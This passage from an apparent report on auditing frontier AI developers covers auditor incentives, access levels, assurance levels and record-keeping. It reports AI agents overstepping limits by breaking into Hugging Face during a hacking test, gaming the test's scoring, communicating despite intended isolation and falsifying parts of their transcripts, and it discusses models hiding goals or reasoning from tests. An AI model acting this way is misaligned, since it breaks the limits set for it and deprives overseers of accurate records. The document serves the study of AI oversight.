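2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees for each audit, while the least accurate received 35,000.

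The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these factories, without having warned the auditors that they might.

| Result at the end of the second year | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors than engineers found a pollutant within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
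| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings of soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

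The factories' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest factories reduced their water pollution. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

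The regulator's willingness to punish bad polluters probably helped, since honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories in the study.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They found signs that the accuracy bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

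3ie, a research organisation that helped fund the study, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The experiment is the best available evidence on who should choose and pay auditors, but AI audits differ from pollution audits in two important ways. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, while two experts may disagree about whether Larch's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, more than there are for AI. The experiment's findings probably apply best to the parts of an AI audit that a second team can repeat, such as checking whether the developer ran a test or whether a filter was on.

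### What the remedies would cost

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. If only three firms can test a model for help with biological weapons, and one of them has consulted for Larch's developer, the regulator can draw from only two. Random assignment also requires the developer to show its secrets to a firm it didn't choose. As a compromise, the regulator could draw the lead auditor at random and let that auditor hire the specialists.

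A regulator could charge developers a levy and pay auditors from the pool, but it would have to set the fee. If the fee is too low, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But insurers care mainly about the losses they cover, and some have begun to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence, though they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

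A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. It removes the temptation to please a future employer, but it also excludes some of the few people who understand the models. Many of these experts own shares in AI companies, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

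Liability makes an auditor pay for negligence, but a small non-profit can't pay for a large disaster and might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which need auditors most. A developer could also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. Legislators could protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted standards, but they would have to make sure someone remained liable for the harm.

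Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades, with extra endorsements for subjects such as biosecurity, and limited roles for people without accreditation. They would also train academics, who already have many of the skills. However, accreditation has little effect on incentives, as in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified.

The United States created the PCAOB to oversee auditors in 2002, after Enron and similar scandals. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects the firms' work and can fine them. Congress still had companies pay their own auditors, and it didn't require them to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified in favour of such a requirement. PCAOB inspectors have since complained repeatedly of careless work and box-ticking.

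Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would pay higher salaries than the government does, draw much of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries, and perhaps let several governments appoint members. It would also compete with auditors for staff. If about 300 people can do this work, an overseer that hired 30 would employ a tenth of them.

That might be a good use of them. Suppose an overseer repeats a random 20% of audits and would always find a skipped test. In the earlier example, the chance that someone discovers the auditor's silence rises from 5% to 24%. The expected cost of silence rises to $12 million, more than the $10 million at stake. The overseer doesn't need to know which auditors are lenient, and honest auditors lose little besides time.

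### A few hundred assessors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Two of the best-known non-profits were small, with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. These numbers have probably grown since, but demand for auditors has grown too, because the six companies that signed the White House accord now need them.

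Large accounting and security firms could supply many more auditors. Their staff know how to test controls and handle confidential information, though few have studied how a model might deceive its testers. Firms that also sell advice on AI would have to avoid selling it to the companies they audit, or they would repeat Arthur Andersen's mistake of consulting for Enron while auditing it.

Assessors depend on developers for access as well as money. Most developers have granted access voluntarily, under confidential contracts that set what assessors may see and publish. Even an assessor funded entirely by donations needs access to the next model, so a developer can put pressure on it without making threats, simply by responding slowly. Pooled fees wouldn't solve this problem, so auditors also need a legal right to the evidence. The Illinois Act will give them that right, but only after the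 developer has chosen them.

Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors in its publications without naming them, so readers can't check whether those assessors are independent. Assessors have begun to set rules for themselves. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on a developer.

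Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Requiring accreditation would bring the firm customers and shut out some cheaper rivals. Her description of the gap still looks right, because the accord lets the company choose its assessor. Her preferred solution deserves more suspicion, since Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications don't help much if the client can still choose its own auditor.

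Others in the debate also have something to gain. Several people who worked on the proposal by Brundage and colleagues come from organisations that assess models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or from the AI Underwriting Company, which has joined an accountants' association to offer certification of AI agents. This doesn't make their argument wrong, and few other people know the subject as well. But their stake in auditing is a reason to give more weight to what they say against their own interest, such as their warning that shallow audits could make things worse.

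### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues for licensed verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. A government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on some risk, and license private experts to check whether products achieve them. Participating developers might receive insurance cover, some protection from lawsuits and an advantage with customers. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers.

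Fathom expects verifiers to compete in a "race to the top" by developing better tests. This could happen if developers wanted the strictest verifier, perhaps because hospitals refused to buy from developers who used a less strict one. But participants at Fathom's workshop observed that demand for independent assurance was still weak.

Legal protection would lead more developers to seek verification, but it would remove much of their reason to want a strict verifier. A developer that could lose a billion-dollar lawsuit has a good reason to want a verifier who finds its mistakes. If a certificate protects it from the lawsuit, it mainly needs the certificate, and the cheapest and most lenient verifier will do.

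Credit rating agencies had a similar role before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators used the agencies' ratings to decide which bonds some investors could hold, so a top rating was valuable to the bank selling the bonds even if nobody believed it. The banks chose and paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

Supporters can answer that the state would withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. But if the state judges verifiers by outcomes, it may wait a long time for evidence of leniency. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the strict verifier has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 82%. The state would therefore have to inspect the verifiers' work as well, and would need many of the experts that licensing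 was supposed to save it from hiring.

Brundage and colleagues think the case for a legal shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way the developer couldn't plausibly have prevented. They warn against giving a broad shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified people. A safer version of Fathom's plan would license verifiers but leave developers fully liable. Fewer developers would probably volunteer, so the state might have to make verification compulsory. One proposal pending in Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

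### Private or government auditors

The main argument for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire the right people. Brundage and colleagues point out that agencies often can't match private salaries, and that officials who don't understand a technology tend to accept whatever the company tells them. Private firms can also grow faster and try different methods. In this view, the government should set standards and supervise the auditors rather than do the audits itself.

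Government auditors have advantages over private ones that don't depend on funding. They don't need the developer's business, a law can let them enter its offices, and they can use secret intelligence about who is trying to steal a model. Britain has also shown that a government can hire in this field, since its AI Security Institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees.

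But a government may want its own country's companies to succeed. In 2019, when journalists questioned Wirecard's accounts, the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against some of the journalists. An American administration that sees AI as a race with China could be tempted to protect its companies in the same way. It might also use audits to punish a company it dislikes.

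In Gujarat's reform, private firms did the audits, while a public body assigned them to clients and had their work checked. The reform is better evidence for private auditing under public oversight than the PCAOB's record is, because it removed the client's choice of auditor as well as adding inspections. For AI, a similar combination could have government testers handle questions that depend on secret intelligence and private auditors do the rest.

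A state could introduce much of this without creating a large new agency. Illinois, for example, could amend its law so that officials draw each developer's auditor from an approved list. New York already makes large developers share the cost of its AI office, and a state could use a similar levy to pay the auditors.

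## What auditors can see and how sure it lets them be

Even an auditor chosen and paid by the state can judge only what the developer lets it see. If Larch's auditor gets a login for three weeks, it can report what Larch did during that time. It needs much more access to say anything about the company's unreleased models or who can switch off the filter.

### Outputs, probabilities and weights

With black-box access, an auditor sends a model questions and sees only the answers, much as a customer does. One working piece of attack code is enough to prove that Larch can do something dangerous, but failing to get any doesn't prove that it can't, because a question the auditor never tried might have worked.

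Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, often the logits, which are the scores a model uses to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Suppose Larch begins a compliant answer to a forbidden request once in 1,000 times. An auditor with black-box access who makes the request 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing only refusals, while one with the logits can see the 0.1% probability on the first attempt. Logits can also help show whether customers are using the model the auditor tested, because the same model should give the same words almost the same probabilities. They can't show what would happen if a thief retrained Larch to stop refusing.

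White-box access lets auditors examine the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. If $200 of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the developer can't claim that a stolen copy would be harmless. But auditors can't tell from the weights whether the developer has a second model in another data centre or whether a manager ignored a warning.

Much of the later debate starts from a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that auditors who can only query a model miss what they could learn by running stronger attacks, studying its internals and fine-tuning it. They also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as training data and the company's own test results.

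*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, from later the same year, treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should accept. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system in question, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. The paper overstates the case when it calls the results guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since some models behave differently under test. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, because black-box access can be necessary without being enough.

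Studies define the access labels differently. In a 2026 study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert count logits as grey-box access (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Brundage and colleagues include them in the "black-box" package for their lowest grade of audit. Readers therefore learn more from a list of what the auditor saw than from the access label.

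What an auditor can learn also depends on which version of the model they get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test versions without safeguards, because these show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. An auditor with black-box access to a version of Larch that never refuses may learn more about the worst case than one who sees the logits of the public version.

### People, decisions and computing records

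Suppose the developer's policy says that two people must approve any change to Larch's filter. An auditor could ask three engineers separately how they last changed it. If all three say they did it alone, the company isn't following its policy. The auditor would learn much less from the engineers about whether Larch could help someone make a weapon, because they may never have tested that.

Auditors need someone to explain which documents matter. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need people more than data. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, which is an exaggeration.

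Records of decisions include minutes, release checklists and messages between staff. An auditor can use their dates to establish whether the safety committee knew about a failed test when it approved Larch's release or heard about it a week later. The auditor can't tell from these records whether approval was the right decision, or what managers agreed in conversation without writing it down.

As described earlier, computing records can show whether a developer had enough unaccounted-for computing power for a large secret training run, but they can't show what a small job was for. They are also among the records developers most want to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as its examples of commercially sensitive material the company can't share publicly.

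### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which extend the limited and reasonable assurance levels used in accounting. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

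| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several versions of a model, with its reasoning and logits, and with filters on or off | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; versions without safeguards | White-box access to all models; training data; computing records that are hard to forge | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure |
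| Access to the company | Written statements; organisation chart; interviews with a few key staff | Safety cases; decision records; past incidents; interviews in several departments | Any process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming | Rerunning some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that customers get the model the auditor tested | Constant automated monitoring; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Checks on the chips, including taking some apart; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
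| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff ignore | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or the chips | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
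| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The auditor reproduced the company's test results, and the company followed its release rules | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
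| Estimated readiness, January 2026 | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At the two lower levels, auditors mostly catch mistakes and assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. At AAL-3, they expect to catch most lies, but still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, in which inspectors assume that a well-funded government may be cheating.

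Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. An Illinois audit therefore couldn't reach AAL-3, however much the auditor saw, because the developer pays for it.

The cost figures are loose estimates with very high uncertainty. If they are roughly right, an AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois. A developer that cared only about money would then have little reason to prefer a thorough audit to a first fine.

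### One claim at four levels

Suppose Larch's developer claims it carried out no undisclosed training run above 10^25 operations last year. With 100,000 chips like those in the earlier compute accounting example, it has 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of that size needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 0.3% of the total, so the auditor has to account for almost everything the chips did. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the auditor could leave ten times as many chip-hours unexplained.

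At AAL-1, the auditor asks whether there was such a run, and an executive signs a statement that there wasn't. The auditor can test Larch for three weeks without learning anything about a model nobody mentioned. The auditor might notice that the organisation chart includes a team training a model that isn't on the company's list. Otherwise, the auditor can report only that the company made the statement and that nothing contradicted it.

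At AAL-2, the auditor gets the computing records, which assign 870 million chip-hours to named projects and leave 6 million unaccounted for, enough for two secret runs. The developer then produces repair records showing that broken chips account for 5 million of these. The remaining 1 million are too few for even one run, so the auditor can now say that no secret run took place if the company's records are accurate. But the auditor has seen only samples of the logs, and a manager could have hidden a run by recording it as customer traffic.

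At AAL-3, the auditor has watched the data centres all year. It can compare the hours recorded as customer traffic with the number of questions customers asked, and ask any engineer what a particular job was for. The computing records are cryptographically signed when the work runs, so they are hard to rewrite afterwards. The auditor can state that there was no such run, unless someone tampered with the monitoring or the company has undisclosed chips.

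At AAL-4, the auditor no longer trusts the monitoring or the list of chips. The chips themselves certify what they ran, and inspectors take some apart to look for tampering. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers repeat the work, visit data centres unannounced, and offer rewards to employees who report unrecorded computing. The auditor can then support the claim even if the company has been trying to cheat, unless it used a method nobody has thought of.

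### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Real engagements don't fit neatly into the levels. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, that is, act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR, the testing non-profit, to review the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the terms of access in unusual detail. From 20 August a small METR team could read the full draft, including passages that Anthropic planned to black out. The team also saw a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It could question Anthropic staff in writing and on calls.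 METR had a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic, which reviewed METR's text before publication but changed nothing.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for incriminating reasoning may learn to write something innocent instead. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the public version would have been very unlikely to find that mistake.

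METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview when it published on 28 October. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but listed nine minor and three significant problems with the argument and evidence. The documents would have suited an AAL-2 audit, but METR still had to take Anthropic's word for several important facts, as at AAL-1.

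In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to the five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic privately disclosed methodological problems in one set of experiments. The problems made the model look more capable of covert sabotage than it probably was, which was reassuring, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments had uncaught problems.

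METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one supporting claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Some of its confidence came from evidence that required no special access, because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

By November 2026 METR could see far more of Anthropic's work but share less of what it saw. It studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company and published its main conclusions about risk. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

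METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could still disagree in public. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can weigh that disagreement, but they have to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

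### METR at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was under way. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what the investigators could and couldn't examine. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards worked, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, plus about 1,300 transcripts of individual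 agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The auditors couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data instead. They also couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators objected that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could use the same check when a company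 selects the data they receive.

Many transcripts were as long as dozens of novels, so nobody could read all this material in six days. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also ran most of the other 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants made mistakes that took a while to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied. An auditor can therefore have access to nearly everything and still depend on a tool it doesn't fully trust.

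The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently more to learn how the test's scoring worked than to steal answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't completely rule out more serious tampering.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the published excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, but METR stated that any other important removals were noted in the text. METR also said it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing choices, although it stands by its conclusions.

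METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost about that much. Most audits won't involve a thousand agents, but those that do may cost much more than estimated.

### Secrets and how to protect them

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another. A hacker who broke into the auditor's computer might find a copy of the model's weights. Logs contain customers' private conversations, which the developer may not be allowed to share under privacy law. Export controls may bar foreign staff from seeing some technical information, even if they never take it out of the building.

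Trade secrets need different protection from weights because they can be much smaller. Suppose Larch's weights fill one terabyte, and the auditor works in a room whose network lets out 10 megabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take about 270 years. But an idea that halved the cost of training Larch might fit on one page, and the auditor could memorize it. To protect such secrets, the developer has to rely on choosing whom to admit, showing them only what they need, and holding them to a contract afterwards.

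The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work in the developer's offices on computers that the developer monitors, but they may come to like the developer's staff. Chiodo worries about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then have to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would reduce the problem, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

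Companies planning a merger sometimes use a clean room, an isolated place or computer system where a few people can study both sides' confidential information. Those people, called a clean team, take no part in business decisions that the information could influence. A developer could set up a clean room for auditors and divide the work so that, for example, a biologist sees the dangerous test results but not the training methods. METR did something similar in its first review of Anthropic, when only a small group of its staff could see the material at first.

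Secure enclaves, which rely on technology more than on trust, are protected parts of a computer chip that keep data and programs hidden even from the machine's owner. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test, and only the result comes out. The auditor can't copy the weights, and the developer can't see the questions and train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software for such audits, has tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that weren't in production.

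None of these arrangements resolves every objection. An enclave could protect customers' conversations if it released only totals, but it would not help an auditor who wants to interview an engineer. Working on-site does not avoid export controls if they apply because of the auditor's nationality. The developer may then need a government licence or a different auditor.

The RUSI taskforce has tried to match protections to risks. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, to identify seven risks of giving outsiders access. These include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords, and access that continues after it should have ended. Their framework rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, ranging from sending the model questions to using the company's computing infrastructure, and assigns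 precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. Under its principles, an auditor who needs only Larch's test logs would get no access to the weights, and the login would expire when the work ended.

This should make arguments about access more specific, since a developer would have to name the danger it fears and say why the usual precautions aren't enough. But the ratings are expert judgements, and Google supported the project and has an interest in how much outsiders see. The framework also leaves out government regulators and open models.

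Only some of these arrangements have been used on production systems, and they are the ones that depend most on trusting people. METR has worked on site at OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed confidential documents about models already in public use, and confined sensitive material to a small team. Developers don't appear to have described a full clean room for an AI audit, or an enclave large enough for a frontier model.

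### The forecast and the position in December 2026

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by the middle of 2026 if people invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. The access came somewhat late, in October, when Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. OpenAI has a pilot with four organisations. Evaluators inside these two companies can now see much of what AAL-2 requires, but nobody has shown that outsiders can see as much at the other frontier developers.

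There are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledged in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors who rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. No published engagement clearly meets all these conditions. AAL-2 is probably feasible at a willing company, but a buyer can't yet ask for an AAL-2 audit and know what it will include.

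Early 2027 looks too soon for AAL-3. An AAL-3 auditor needs the authority to examine any system or decision, which an employee lacks despite being able to see a great deal. The proposal also requires an oversight body that receives unredacted reports and can inspect the auditors' work, and no such body exists for frontier AI. Money is less of an obstacle than it was, since Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 is even less likely, because it depends on verification hardware that was still at the research stage in January.

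The gap makes promises to slow down harder to verify. Krywko reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed using embedded evaluators to verify that they did. The evaluators would have to establish that a company had no large undisclosed training run, which requires at least AAL-3. With their current access, they could probably catch a company that broke its promise carelessly, but not one that had planned to hide it.

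## The records kept and the report issued

Access is of little use if the developer kept no records. Suppose Larch's auditor arrives in November and asks why the company released the model in May. The head of testing has left. The remaining staff know that the release went well, so even if they answer honestly, they probably remember fewer doubts than they had at the time. When METR asked Anthropic in 2025 how it had trained a model, the company's first answer proved too confident once staff looked into the details.

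Notes written before a release are better evidence than accounts written afterward, because the people writing them don't yet know how the release will turn out or what an auditor will ask. They can still lie, but they have to make the lie fit everyone else's records.

Accountants are strict about audit records. *Section 5097* of the California Business and Professions Code creates a presumption that an auditor didn't carry out a procedure missing from the file, and the auditor has to prove otherwise. The PCAOB explains in an appendix to *AS 1215* that it proposed the same presumption but dropped the wording after critics objected that courts might treat it as a rule of evidence. It kept most of the substance, so an auditor with a gap in the file must find other persuasive evidence of the work, and a spoken explanation isn't enough by itself.

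These rules cover only the auditor's records, but the same reasoning applies to the client's. If Larch's developer has no record of a test, the auditor shouldn't assume the test took place.

### What a developer should keep

The law requires little record-keeping so far. The Illinois General Assembly's section on frameworks and audits requires developers to keep the audit report and anything they redact from published documents, but doesn't mention the underlying logs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the pending federal bills, would require the largest developers and their assessors to keep the supporting materials for at least five years.

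A standard could require the records below. The periods are suggestions, most of them based on the Illinois rule for the audit report.

| Record | Who writes it | How long to keep it | Protection from alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions and configurations, including filter settings and tools | Release software, at every change | Deployment plus five years | A digital fingerprint of each version, held outside the company |
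| Training and test logs, including failed and abandoned runs | Training and testing software | Test logs: deployment plus five years. Bulky training logs: until the next two audits are finished | Storage that lets staff add entries but not edit them; nightly fingerprints |
| Safety case, in every version | The team that wants to release the model | Deployment plus five years | Numbered, signed versions; old ones stay readable |
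| Release decisions and dissent | The committee's secretary; dissenters write their own reasons | Deployment plus five years, or five years from a decision not to release | Signatures within days; a copy with the internal auditors |
| Incidents and near misses | Whoever notices, then the investigator | Ten years, because later models may share the cause | Consecutive numbers, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap |
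| Exceptions to policy | The person who asks; the person who approves signs | Five years after the exception ends | Software that refuses the change without an approval number |

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash. If the developer sends the auditor a hash of its test logs every night, the auditor can check in November that nobody has edited the logs from May, without having read them in the meantime. This check can't detect tests that were never logged. Someone outside the company has to hold the hashes, because otherwise an employee who altered a log could replace the original hash with a new one.

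### From the system card to the test log

Suppose the system card for Larch, published on 14 May, states that specialists got past the filter in 12 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.6%. The developer's framework forbids a release if the rate is above 1%. The auditor works backwards from the card:

1. The minutes of 12 May show that the release committee relied on version 4 of the safety case. One member dissented because the specialists had tried only English.
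2. Version 4 takes its figure from test run 31, on 6 May.
3. The report on run 31 gives hashes for the weights and the filter settings. They match the version that customers received, so the company tested what it sold.
4. The raw log contains 2,000 attempts, with 12 marked as successes. The auditor reads 200 of the attempts and agrees with the markings.

The auditor then compares the test logs with the computing records and finds that run 30, on 4 May, has no log. An engineer says it crashed, but the computing records show that it lasted nine hours, as long as run 31. If the specialists succeeded in 40 of 2,000 attempts that day, the success rate was 2%, twice the limit, and the rate across both runs was 1.3%. The developer would then have published only the better result.

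The card reports run 31 correctly, but nobody can confirm that it includes every run. If the company saved the version it tested on 4 May, specialists could attack it again and estimate how good the filter was, but their results wouldn't show what the committee knew when it approved the release.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down what a test will measure and what will count as success before they run it. Developers could do the same. If run 30 had been on a list of planned tests, the company would have had to explain the missing result in May, when people still remembered the run.

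### Policy and practice

A company's policies and organisation charts describe how it is meant to work, so incident records, test outputs and logs are much better evidence of what it actually does. Gomez and colleagues class these last three as operational and technical information.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) call for evidence of both a company's policies and its practices, but the balance varies between checks. To check secure development, the auditor gets a list of every model the company built or changed during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs to find any that are missing. The auditor then looks for proof that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing before release. To check the company's audit policy, the auditor mostly confirms that the policy exists, that a senior person approved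 it, that staff had training and that someone reviewed it recently, so a company could pass most of this check with a policy that nobody follows.

Suppose Larch's developer requires two people to approve every change to the filter. The configuration log lists 340 changes during the year, and 322 of them have approval records. The register of exceptions explains 5 of the other 18, so 13 changes broke the rule. An auditor who read only the policy would not have found them. Because software wrote the log, the auditor can check all 340 changes instead of a sample.

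### Missing evidence and written assurances

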